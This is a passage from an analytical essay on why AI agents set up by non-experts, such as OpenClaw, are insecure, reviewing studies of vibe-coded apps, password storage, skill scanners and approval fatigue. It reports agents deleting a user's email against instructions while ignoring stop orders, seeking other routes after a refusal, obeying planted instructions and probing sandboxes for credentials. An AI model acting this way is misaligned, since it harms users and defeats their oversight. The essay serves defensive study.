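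By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's machine without her approval, which makes such mistakes more harmful. OpenClaw describes this default as intentional for setups with a single trusted owner. It spares her constant questions, but it relies on every command reflecting her wishes, which wasn't true in the cases above.

### Which failures an informed owner could have prevented

The table assigns each failure to its main cause, counting OpenClaw's owner as the builder.

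| Failure | Main cause | Could a well-informed owner have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control page open to the internet on an ordinary machine | Builder's setting | Yes |
| Control page open to the network in a container | Maker's default | Yes, by checking how the container was connected |
| Missing or one-letter password | Builder's setting, which the maker allowed | Yes |
| Forwarded connections treated as local | Maker's default, combined with the builder's proxy | Yes, by keeping the page off the internet |
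| Stranger accepted because of a display name | Software flaw | On some messaging services |
| Token stolen by a malicious website | Software flaw | Not before the fix, except by avoiding the link |
| Keys stolen by a skill | Malicious add-on | Often, by installing few skills and reading them first |
| Email or records deleted by mistake | Model behaviour, with no approval by default | Partly, by requiring approval and keeping backups |
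| Planted instructions obeyed | Model behaviour | Not reliably, but she could limit the damage |
| Data leaked by Moltbook | Setting chosen by Moltbook's builder | Only by staying away |

SecurityScorecard's researchers think agents inherit old kinds of weakness and amplify them. Their report, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, names access and exposed infrastructure, not autonomy, as the immediate risk. This fits the first four rows, which are also the failures an internet scan detects best, but not Kukuy's email, which required no open page. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* concludes nearly the opposite, that the risks belong to agents in general. But a gateway that accepts "a" as a password is a fault in one product, and its developers could fix it.

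The table cannot show which cause did the most harm, because the available figures count exposed pages, reported flaws, malicious skills and leaked accounts, not victims. One instance can also appear under several causes. For example, an old version with an open control page involves a software flaw, a choice by its owner and the owner's failure to install the fix, any one of which might have been enough to let an attacker in.

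Knowledge would also have helped owners with failures they could not prevent. To limit what a thief or a malfunctioning model could reach, they could have run OpenClaw on a separate machine, given it a new email account instead of their own, and installed each fix promptly. But these precautions remove much of OpenClaw's appeal, because people wanted an assistant that could read their mail and act in their accounts. An expert who wanted the same assistant would have had to accept some of the same risks.

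## Whether lack of competence explains insecure agents

According to premise 4, new builders' agents are less safe because their builders don't know the rules. A well-informed owner could have kept OpenClaw's control page off the internet. But the page could also be left open for other reasons, and a scan for exposed pages can't show whether their owners knew about the danger.

### Four explanations for an unsafe agent

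Suppose the shop owner has given her agent a database password that lets it delete orders. She may never have heard of read-only credentials. If that is why she did it, a short lesson would help.

She may also know about them but give the rule low priority because she wants the agent running before the Christmas rush. She would then learn nothing new from a lesson, but she might follow the rule if somebody asked her to, or if the product made read-only access the quicker choice.

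Or she may wrongly believe that the product has already restricted the agent. The vendor could address this by listing what the product does not restrict, or by adding the restriction she assumed it had.

Finally, she may face a problem that nobody has solved, such as prompt injection when her agent must act on whatever strangers ask. More training would not give her a complete defence, so she would have to give the agent less to do or accept the risk. The database password is not such a problem, because read-only credentials work.

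These causes can overlap. Someone who thinks security is unimportant has little reason to learn about it, and someone who trusts the product may not know there is anything to learn.

### What an audit of 200 applications found

The largest body of evidence concerns vibe-coded applications. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for traces of two AI programming tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. They discarded very small, very large and poorly documented projects, then kept only those that an AI model had started and in which it had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the lines. This left 9,041 applications, including 8,695 web applications. The researchers could reach 984 of these on the public internet and audited a random 200.

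Two AI programming agents, each with two sets of auditing instructions, examined every application and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and tested whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, and two of them checked what remained, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one, and the researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high. Two security specialists who had not helped design the audit reviewed 20 applications without seeing its results, and found nothing the audit had missed.

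The 91.0% estimate for the 984 applications has a margin of error of about four percentage points. It is weaker evidence about applications with private code or those made with other tools.

The study also has no comparison group of professionally written software. Deng and colleagues found faulty access control in 64% of the audited applications, and they print OWASP's figure of 3.74% beside their own. They warn readers not to compare the two directly, because OWASP's data cover different software and were collected with different methods. Four AI audits and a manual check would probably find more flaws in any software than an ordinary scan does. To learn whether vibe-coded applications are worse, researchers would have to run the same audit on applications that professionals wrote.

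The study also does not establish who the builders were. It selects projects by how much code a model wrote, so it would include a security engineer's weekend project written by Claude Code. The finding that 91.0% of the applications had flaws is therefore not specific to beginners.

These applications are also only indirect evidence about AI agents, because agents wrote them but most are ordinary websites. Some of the same flaws can also occur in agents. The most common one, faulty access control, lets people see other people's records, and the lookup tool in the shop's agent has this flaw. If the shop owner had asked a model to write her agent, it could have made the same mistakes. But the audit did not test how well an agent resists planted instructions or whether it misunderstands its owner.

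### Forgotten, deprioritised or never recognised

To find out how each vulnerability arose, two of the authors read the faulty code, its history and the comments around it. They sorted the causes into eight failure modes in three classes.

| Class | What went wrong | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | A protection covered some parts of the application but not others | 110 | 9.3% |
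| Forgotten | A security task marked for later never got done | 50 | 4.2% |
| Deprioritised | The design was good enough only for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| Deprioritised | A repair weakened a protection to make an error go away | 100 | 8.4% |
| Never recognised | The code broke a security rule that the request didn't mention | 658 | 55.5% |
| Never recognised | The model left a security step to the user, who didn't take it | 72 | 6.1% |
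| Never recognised | The model relied on a technical feature or fact it had invented | 13 | 1.1% |
| Never recognised | The instructions themselves were unsafe | 9 | 0.8% |

One application let anyone log in as a registered user by entering that user's email address. A comment in the code said to add the password check later. In another application, the instructions told the model to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher so that the key could be published safely. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with one a few places further along in the alphabet. Whoever approved that instruction clearly didn't understand encryption.

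The never-recognised class contains 63.4% of the vulnerabilities, which seems to support premise 4, but the researchers did not ask the builders what they knew. A builder who postpones a task may say so in a comment, but if she knows a rule and silently ignores it, the code looks the same as if she had never heard of it. In some of the 658 cases in this class, the builder may therefore have known the rule and given it low priority. In others, she may have wrongly trusted the model to handle security, and so had no reason to mention it in her request.

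The classes also mix the builder's knowledge with the model's. A model may be able to state and apply a rule when asked, but still break it when nobody mentions security.

### Replaying the mistakes

Deng and colleagues tested this with 70 of the vulnerabilities. They restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again and checked whether the flaw came back. The baseline was a short request of the kind a beginner might write, given to GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. Seven other versions each changed one part of this setup. They ran every version three times on every task, for a total of 1,680 runs.

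| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 of 210 | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 of 210 | 11.0% |
| Agent has an added security skill | 25 of 210 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 of 210 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 of 210 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 55 of 210 | 26.2% |
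| Weaker model | 83 of 210 | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 of 210 | 45.7% |

The phrase about production prevented more flaws than any other change, although it contains no security rule. Among the flaws that came from unmentioned rules, it reduced the rate from 24.2% to 6.1%. The model must therefore have been able to follow many of these rules already, and the phrase led it to give them more weight. The researchers class these flaws as a knowledge defect, but at least in the model, the cause looks more like low priority. In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a repair.

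A builder can type "ready for production" without any security training, but she needs a reason to. The phrase also doesn't guarantee a safe application, since one run in nine still reproduced the flaw. When the original instructions had been unsafe, the flaw returned more often with the phrase (3 of 12 runs) than without it (1 of 12), but these runs cover only four vulnerabilities, so the difference could be chance.

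Detailed technical requests led to the least secure applications. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent followed these requests too literally and had less room for its own judgment about security. The result doesn't show that experts make less secure applications, because the researchers wrote the requests themselves, and a real expert could also have specified the protections or read the resulting code. But it does suggest that knowing how to program, without thinking about security, may not help and could even do harm.

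Chance also affects whether the code is secure. In 22% of the combinations of task and version, three identical runs produced both secure and insecure code. Two builders with the same knowledge could therefore type the same request and get applications that differ in safety.

### Programmers who knew how to store passwords

Experiments with human programmers distinguish more directly between not knowing how to make software secure and not prioritizing it, because researchers can ask only some participants for security. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to program the registration page of a social network. They explicitly asked half of the students to store passwords securely and told the others that the study was about the usability of programming frameworks.

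A well-known way to store passwords safely is to store a hash, a scrambled version of the password that a thief can't easily reverse. The program first adds random text, called a salt, to each password so that two people with the same password get different hashes. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7, with 6 points corresponding to good industry practice.

None of the ten students who weren't asked to protect the passwords did so at all. Of the ten who were asked, seven added some protection and four reached 6 points. In an earlier trial, some students who hadn't thought of security went back and added it when they reached the questions about it in the final survey. The researchers concluded that participants had the skills to add security but hadn't thought it necessary.

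The students' ratings of their own security expertise also give no sign that those who protected the passwords knew the most. On a scale from 4 to 28, the students who received no request, none of whom protected the passwords, rated themselves slightly higher on average (16.2) than those who received one (14.8). The student with the lowest self-rating, 8, reached 6 points using Spring, a framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords. However, these are self-ratings from very small groups.

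Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues later extended the experiment to 40 students in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018). Of the 20 students who were asked to store passwords securely, 14 tried to, compared with 2 of the 20 who weren't asked.

Students in a laboratory know that no real passwords are at risk, and many of them said they would have done better for an employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, therefore posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance programmers for €100 or €200 each. They left one out of the main comparison because he suspected a study. The employer's request for security still made a large difference when the programmers believed the work was real. Of the 21 freelancers who received the request, 13 delivered some protection at first, compared with 4 of the 21 who did not receive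 it.

The quality of the work gives more support to ignorance as an explanation. Only 5 of the 21 freelancers who received the request reached 6 points with their first submission. The "start-up" asked the 18 freelancers who delivered passwords as plain text to store them securely. Twelve of them then added a hash, but only four of the 12 reached 6 points. Three others used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters that anyone can convert back. One of them, who thought it "very tough to decrypt", had tried to follow the rule but didn't know how.

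Other poor work was deliberate. One freelancer knew Base64 was the wrong technique but used it anyway, although the job description had asked for security. Another wanted an extra €20 to add protection. Most freelancers who discussed the matter thought clients who want security should ask for it. Doubling the pay had no statistically significant effect, but with about ten people per group, the study could have detected only a large one.

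The request makes the results harder to interpret because it both tells programmers that the client cares and reminds them that the task involves security. A student who knows how to hash a password but doesn't think of it while struggling with a database has the skill and may also have good intentions. The experiments therefore show that most of these programmers could have done more, but show less clearly why they didn't.

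People often don't know when they are making a mistake. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, a 2021 study of password storage, reports that developers who stored passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice. Of the 30 freelancers who said they would store passwords securely without being told, 14 had first submitted insecure work. A survey that asks builders whether they follow a rule could therefore miss both those who don't know the rule and those who know it but neglect it.

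The shop owner differs from all these participants. Fifteen of the 20 students in the 2017 experiment had stored passwords before, while she may never have heard of a hash. The experiments show that giving security a low priority is enough to make trained people produce insecure work, but ignorance may still matter among people with no training. A request for security would help her only if she knew how to meet it or her tools could meet it for her.

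### When an AI model supplies the knowledge

An AI assistant could meet such a request for her. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, repeated the password experiment with 21 students in 2023. Some were asked for security, some were told to use an AI assistant, some were given both instructions, and some were given neither.

Of the five students with both instructions, four delivered a working program with hashed passwords. One of them didn't know what a salt was but copied ChatGPT's code and reached 6 points. None of the five students without instructions protected the passwords, but none got their program to store data either, so some might have added protection later. The groups are too small for firm conclusions. In a larger experiment with 80 freelancers, Yardim and colleagues found that asking for security significantly improved the results,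 and that AI assistance did not weaken this effect.

A screen recording shows that ChatGPT suggested bcrypt, a good method of hashing passwords, to one student in the middle of a longer answer. The student copied everything in the answer except that suggestion, and later said that they had not been aware of security but would have stored the passwords securely for a company. Good advice from the tool was not enough, because the student had no reason to use it.

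Others gave up good protection because it was inconvenient. Two students tried to follow ChatGPT's advice to use bcrypt, had trouble adding the library, and asked for a method that needed no setup. Both ended up with weaker protection, and one left out the salt. They had agreed to store the passwords securely and knew that ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, so neither ignorance nor indifference quite describes what happened.

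There is also some evidence of misplaced trust. Yardim and colleagues summarise a study by Perry and colleagues in which 47 students and professional developers solved security tasks. Those who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure. Participants who distrusted the assistant and wrote careful requests had fewer vulnerabilities in their code, so trust may have been part of the problem. The assistant was an early OpenAI model. Today's tools may produce better code, but more reliable tools could make people check less.

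### An expert's deleted email

If ignorance were the main cause, experts should seldom make these mistakes. Yet in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to its user, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta. According to Tom's Hardware, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and had told it not to act until she said so. It also ignored two orders to stop. She wrote in a 23 February post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

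Accounts differ on how much Yue lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of emails in an AI-written summary, while others report the entire inbox. The cause is clearer. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it asked before acting. The real inbox was too large for the same instruction to work. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", in which the software shortens earlier text when the context grows too long and can lose an instruction in the process.

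Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She knew that the agent should ask for approval, but she relied on an instruction in its context to enforce that rule. Most of the builders Lyu and colleagues surveyed preferred to enforce important limits in the software around the model. The agent only needed to read the inbox to suggest what to delete, so a read-only credential would have prevented the loss whatever happened to her instruction. Her trial had also gone well, which gave her a reason to trust the agent.

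Yue's case shows that expertise in AI doesn't guarantee safe use of an agent, but it is weaker evidence about specialists in access control. Her field is the behaviour of AI models, and a person can know a great deal about this without having worked in software security. If she hasn't worked in security, she counts as a new builder by the definition used here.

In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) drew on their work as researchers and practitioners and ran a security scanner on seven early prototypes that experienced developers had vibe-coded. The scanner reported 970 issues. They list 801 as high severity and 113 as medium, without accounting for the other 56, and they describe no manual check of the results. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, checking eliminated nearly half of the reports left after duplicates were removed, so the true number of flaws in the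 prototypes could be much lower. The scan and the "eyes closed" remark from Lyu and colleagues' interviews are slight evidence that skilled people also get insecure code when they let a model write it quickly.

### What expert failures leave open

A defender of premise 4 can reply that experts' failures don't show that expertise is useless. If 1% of experts' agents and 10% of beginners' agents caused damage in a year, there would still be many stories about experts' failures. Journalists are also more likely to write about a Meta director who loses her email than about a shop owner who does. Nobody knows how many experts ran OpenClaw without trouble, so a list of their accidents isn't enough to calculate a failure rate.

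The reply is sound, but it leaves the defender without evidence that beginners fail more often. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Acar and colleagues gave security tasks to 307 GitHub users. According to Naiakshina and colleagues' summaries, 162 stored login data securely. Being a student or a professional made no measurable difference, nor did a background in security, but participants with more programming experience tended to produce more secure solutions. Among the 43 freelancers, experience with the programming language had no measurable effect. These results make it less likely that general expertise helps a great deal, at least with passwords. They can't settle the question for agents, which require more decisions from the builder and which fewer people have practice building.

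A better test would have beginners and people trained in software security set up the shop's email agent with the same product, deadline and pay. The researchers would ask a random half of each group for a secure agent, and give a random half a short lesson on the settled rules. Without the lesson, a difference between the two groups wouldn't prove that knowledge caused it, because trained people may also be more cautious or more experienced. Some participants could also receive a plain list of what the product does not protect. Testers who didn't know who had built each agent would then check its login and credentials and send it hostile emails.

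| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Trained people do better, and the lesson brings beginners much closer to them |
| Low priority | Both groups do poorly until somebody asks for security, and the lesson alone changes little |
| Misplaced trust | The list of missing protections leads people to add them |
| Unsolved problem | Trained people's agents fail against hostile emails about as often as beginners' agents, even after a request for security |

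After participants hand in their agents, they should also look for flaws in them. Someone who immediately points to the password that allows orders to be deleted knew the rule but didn't apply it.

If 40% of agents were secure in one group and 60% in the other, the researchers would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The password experiments had about ten people in most groups. Naiakshina and colleagues paid each freelancer €200. At that rate, 200 participants would cost €40,000, though people trained in security might ask for more.

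## What tools can do for builders who do not know security

The first half of premise 5, that tools can supply what new builders lack, could be true whatever makes their agents insecure. But it depends on how much the user still has to do. A protection that the shop owner has to find, configure and monitor may be of little use to her, because she may not know she needs it.

### Six remedies, from least to most demanding

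| Remedy | What the builder has to do | What it decides for her |
|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults and managed hosting | Leave the settings alone | Who can reach the agent, how they log in, who updates it |
| Ready-made sandbox | Install it and choose what goes inside | Where the agent runs |
| Restricted credentials | Choose what each credential permits | What the agent can do with an account |
| Scanner for skills | Interpret its warnings | Which clearly harmful skills to keep out |
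| Approval requests | Read and judge each one | Nothing, because every action comes back to her |
| Written security instructions | Know to ask for security, and check the result | Nothing for certain, because the model may not comply |

Pasting a paragraph of security rules into a request takes seconds, but a builder who can't read code has no way to tell whether the model followed them.

### Defaults and managed hosting

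The login that OpenClaw made mandatory in January is one secure default, and a spending limit can be another. Zheng and colleagues advise OpenClaw owners to pay their model provider in advance instead of linking a credit card. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, the service stops when the money runs out, even if nobody is watching.

With managed hosting, the vendor runs the agent on its own machines, isolates it from other customers' agents and installs updates. This only helps if the vendor takes responsibility for that work. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, testers from IBM Research describe a commercial platform where customers could assemble chatbots from ready-made tools and publish them. The company treated the platform as a playground and set few restrictions, because it expected customers to add safeguards before serious use. The testers found that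 the agents' code was poorly isolated from the company's internal systems, and that leftover files could let one customer see another's data. A customer without security training would probably not have noticed these problems and could not have fixed them.

The makers of the other product tested, an assistant for fixing software, had relied on a cloud system that had hosted ordinary programs safely. The system was monitored for suspicious activity from outside, so the agent's actions, which came from a trusted internal service, raised no alarm. Even professional hosts can therefore make wrong assumptions about agents.

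### Sandboxes and restricted credentials

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) presents an open-source sandbox for programming agents. The sandbox treats the agent as untrusted and lets it work inside a container without asking permission at each step. The agent can install programs and run whatever it writes there, but it cannot reach the developer's other files. The developer still has to choose which project goes into the container.

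A sandbox also has to keep keys away from the agent. The agent needs a key to reach its language model, and an attacker could get the agent to disclose it. Vyskočil and colleagues therefore argue that the key must stay outside the container, hidden from the agent. A separate program can add the key to each request as it leaves the container. Wang and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini support this precaution, since 16 of 29 attempts to explore the system succeeded, including attempts to find files containing credentials.

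Vyskočil and colleagues don't think their approach is feasible yet for general-purpose agents, because people deliberately give these agents their email accounts and credit card numbers. The shop's agent has the same problem, so its safety depends more on what its credentials allow. A product could make the safe choice easier by offering read-only access to the order database first and requiring an extra step for anything more. But only the owner can decide whether the agent should change delivery addresses.

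### How well scanners detect harmful skills

A scanner checks a skill before the owner installs it. ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, uses three. VirusTotal passes the files to about 70 antivirus programs and similar services. A second scanner searches code and text for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, checks, partly with a language model, whether a skill's instructions give it too much power for its purpose.

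*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners' results for 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, and in 81.9% of these cases only one did. All three flagged 468, which is 0.69% of all the skills and 1.31% of the flagged ones. Zheng and colleagues cite the 0.69% straight after the figure for flagged skills, so readers could easily mistake it for a share of those skills.

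The 81.9% is partly due to SkillSpector flagging 32,856 skills, nearly half the total, compared with 5,225 for VirusTotal and 4,434 for the pattern scanner. Even if SkillSpector had also flagged every skill that the other two did, at least 70.6% of flagged skills would still have had only one flag. But the scanners do disagree, since the agreement between any two of them was close to zero after correcting for chance.

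The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. SkillSpector often flags a skill because it could do a lot of damage, whether or not its maker intends any. One skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to her computer got a risk score of 100, although the marketplace's review found it clean. That review, also automatic, classed 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these, and SkillSpector only 14. Because a language model made the final judgments, the study can show how much the scanners agree but not how often they are right.

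To find out how often the scanners are right, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two experienced reviewers examine 180 skills without seeing their results. The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, a broader category than malware. The scanner based on a language model caught 61% of these skills, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged 24%. The percentages apply to a pool of 276 skills the researchers could match exactly to archived copies, so they may differ for the whole marketplace.

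Scanners can do better on skills known to be malicious. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) introduces a scanner that uses a language model to read the instructions and then runs skills in a sandbox. In a test, it flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 harmless ones, while other scanners missed up to 89% of the malicious ones. The companion paper, *SkillVetBench* (2026), reports large gaps in detecting attacks written in plain language. VirusTotal caught three of the nine skills that tampered with an agent's stored memories.

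However, the researchers were testing their own scanner, and the test included only 22 harmless skills. The scanner raised no false alarms on them, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%. In a marketplace of 65,000 mostly harmless skills, that rate would produce thousands of false warnings.

When a scan finds known malware, the marketplace can refuse to distribute the skill. For other results, the shop owner has to judge whether the skill's access fits its purpose. A skill that prints postage labels needs customers' addresses but has no obvious need to read their emails. A scanner can list the access a skill requests, but it has no information about what the owner wants the skill to do.

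### Testing OpenClaw's built-in defences

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw with each of six language models. The defence rate over all 47 ranged from 17% with DeepSeek V3.2 to 83% with Claude Opus 4.6, and the average for the six models was about 45%. Zheng and colleagues report the overall average as 17%, but in the original paper that is the average for one category, attempts to leave the sandbox. This category has only three scenarios, or 18 trials across the six models, so the agent probably resisted in three of them.

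The sandbox in this test was just a folder that the agent was supposed to stay in. In the basic test, the researchers recorded attempts to leave it but didn't block them, so the 17% measures how often the model declined to leave, not how well an enforced sandbox would hold. Shan and colleagues recommend containers or virtual machines (simulated computers) because you can't rely on an agent to stay in a folder.

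The researchers then added a defence layer that checks each tool request against known patterns of attack and asks a person to approve risky ones. It blocked 18 more attacks across the six models, which raised the average share blocked from about 45% to 51%. The choice of model made a much larger difference, so a product that comes with a more resistant model could protect a beginner more than this layer would. No real owners took part in the test, so it doesn't show how many of the dangerous requests they would have approved.

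### Whether people read approval requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of this programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A test that the website Hyrax summarises is better evidence because the right answer was always to refuse. People saw a disguised dangerous command 1,053 times and stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

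An automatic classifier, a program that sorts actions as acceptable or dangerous, stopped 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands and did not get worse during a session. It missed the other 116, which is a reason to keep a sandbox around the agent. Anthropic now uses automatic checks instead of manual review by default on its individual and team plans. The company benefits if customers trust this feature, so an independent test would be valuable.

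Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed and concludes that they read plans more carefully than single requests. People may also reject plans because they want the program to work differently, so the figure doesn't measure attention to security. But it suggests that tools should ask for fewer, larger decisions. The shop owner might think carefully about one rule, such as never sending order details to an address that isn't on the order, even if she wouldn't read forty replies in an evening.

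People who know about the dangers don't necessarily read more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. It was 70% among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. The developers were describing their own habits, and some may be more willing than others to admit carelessness.

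*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines recorded decisions and finds that people who repeatedly reviewed code from GitHub's agent, Copilot, became about nine percentage points more likely to approve it. The code may have improved, but reviewers who had seen the work of several agents became more likely to approve code from most of them. This fits with reviewers growing less strict with practice, though several agents may also have improved at once. Approving finished code is a different task from approving an agent's action, but both can become a habit.

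Some approval requests are hard to judge even for a user who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent do everything without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup program doesn't show what the program contains. A collection of reports like this can't show how often approval works.

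Better design would help with some of this. Codex can limit its requests to actions outside the agent's sandbox, which leaves users with fewer to read. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that a request show whether the user could undo the action, so that irreversible ones stand out. It also warns that after a refusal, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing. One practitioner who had refused several requests could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit. The software therefore needs to enforce a refusal with a rule that stops the agent from reaching the same result another way.

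### What one paragraph of security instructions changed

Builders who ask a model to write software can also ask it to make the software secure. Deng and colleagues saw fewer old flaws return when the request mentioned production use. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested a full paragraph of security rules on complete web applications. The rules included salting and hashing passwords, keeping secrets out of the code, checking user input and limiting whose records a person could open. He wrote 100 specifications, from small utilities to platforms with several kinds of user. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built from every specification twice, once with the paragraph and once without, for a total of 400 applications.

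The same set of scanners examined all 400 applications and reported 6,721 findings, not counting those that Andročec set aside as likely false alarms.

| Result | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Serious findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| Serious findings in outside packages | 198 | 344 |
| Outside packages listed per application | About 3 | About 6 |

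After adjustment for tool, language and application complexity, the number of findings fell by 35%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The effect was similar for both tools. It seemed weaker in complicated applications, but the evidence is not conclusive.

The tools often installed extra packages to satisfy an instruction about passwords or logins, even when the application had no use for a login. In one group of applications without user accounts, 95% of those with the paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 45% of those without it. Someone has to keep each added package up to date, and its flaws may affect the application.

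Serious package warnings rose, but the number of warnings per package did not in the cases Andročec could compare directly, so the rise doesn't mean that the paragraph made the tools choose worse packages on average. Three packages accounted for all the serious warnings that appeared only with the longer requests. Twelve applications that used only alternatives to such packages had no serious package warnings, while the 67 that used at least one had about five each. This pattern only hints that naming safer packages in the paragraph would help, because Andročec noticed it afterwards and did not assign the packages at random.

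Fewer findings also need not mean proportionally less risk. Suppose a scan of the shop's website reports nine findings. One is a flaw that lets customers open one another's orders, with an expected loss of €900 a year. The other eight are missing browser protections, worth €10 a year each, so the total is €980. The paragraph might reduce the nine findings to six in any of these ways:

| What changes | Findings left | Expected yearly loss |
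|---|---|---|
| The order flaw and two minor findings disappear | 6 | €60 |
| Three minor findings disappear | 6 | €950 |
| Four minor findings disappear, and a new package adds one worth €100 | 6 | €1,040 |

The number of findings falls by a third in all three cases, but the loss falls by 94% in the first, falls by 3% in the second and rises by 6% in the third. Most of the reduction in the experiment was in findings such as missing browser protections and cookie settings, though serious findings in the applications' own code also fell by nearly half. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the findings. The longer request also led the tools to build more, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the request's security content from the effect of its length and detail.

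These applications were websites, not agents. A builder can also put security rules into the instructions that an agent reads while it works, but this is less dependable than having a model write the rules into the software. Vyskočil and colleagues report that agents sometimes break the rules in their instructions, apologise and soon break them again. Someone can inspect a rule written in code, and it applies every time.

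### A guide and add-on for non-technical owners

Zheng and colleagues wrote a seven-step guide for OpenClaw owners without a technical background. The steps are to run the agent under an ordinary user account, install skills only from the official store and scan them, turn on the sandbox, make backups and require confirmation for risky actions, keep keys out of chats, pay in advance, and back up before updates. A one-page reference card summarises them. The guide tells owners to install security fixes immediately and wait three to five days before installing other updates, which is easier to apply than the conflicting rules about updating and pinning.

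Some of the guide's steps still require technical knowledge. It tells owners to store keys in "environment variables", which are settings that programs can read, and to check release notes for security fixes. It also tells them to reject skills that ask for more access than they need. An owner might recognise that a timer doesn't need access to a camera, but she would find it harder to judge what access an email skill needs.

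The researchers also supply an OpenClaw skill that they say automates "key security configurations" from the guide. They don't list the settings it changes, so a reader can't tell which steps the owner still has to do. They offer the skill on their own website, but their guide tells people to install skills only from the official store, so an owner who followed the guide strictly would have to refuse it.

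Zheng and colleagues did not test the guide or add-on with non-technical users and leave that to future work. The steps are mostly sensible, but we don't know whether beginners can follow them or would keep the protections on. A simple test would give half of a group of new owners the guide and add-on, then check everyone's settings after a day and after a month.

### Protection that requires no expertise

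The IBM testers want researchers to supply "plug-and-play" protections, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple command. Experts would have to get the sandbox right once, so thousands of builders wouldn't each have to. The testers argue that teaching everyone to secure agents is the wrong goal, because agents now touch so many parts of a computer system that ordinary developers and users can't be expected to understand all the ways to attack them. The two tests support part of this argument, since even companies with formal security reviews had released agents with serious weaknesses.

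But a standard sandbox can't provide the access rules the testers also recommend, which depend on who is asking and which data the agent would open. For the shop, such a rule has to match each email to the person who placed the order. A ready-made tool can enforce this rule, but someone has to specify how the shop identifies customers.

People may also switch protections off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring. Users who tire of approval requests can turn them all off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to allow everything sooner or later if an agent asks at every step. This is less of a problem with a login or a read-only credential, which rarely gets in the way once it is set up. Tool makers can therefore reduce the problem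 by enforcing limits in the background and interrupting users only for actions that matter.

Another objection is that people who feel protected may take more risks. The shop owner might install a sandbox and then connect her main email account because she thinks the sandbox makes it safe. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this objection little support. If safeguards encouraged risk-taking, developers who used more of them should have given their agents more freedom, but none of the 110 comparisons between freedom and safeguards showed a statistically significant relationship. Developers who gave agents more freedom also didn't compensate by checking more carefully, and in 48 of 77 comparisons they were more likely to approve actions without close review. A survey at one point in time can't show how people change after they install a protection, so the question is still open.

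### What tools can settle for the email agent

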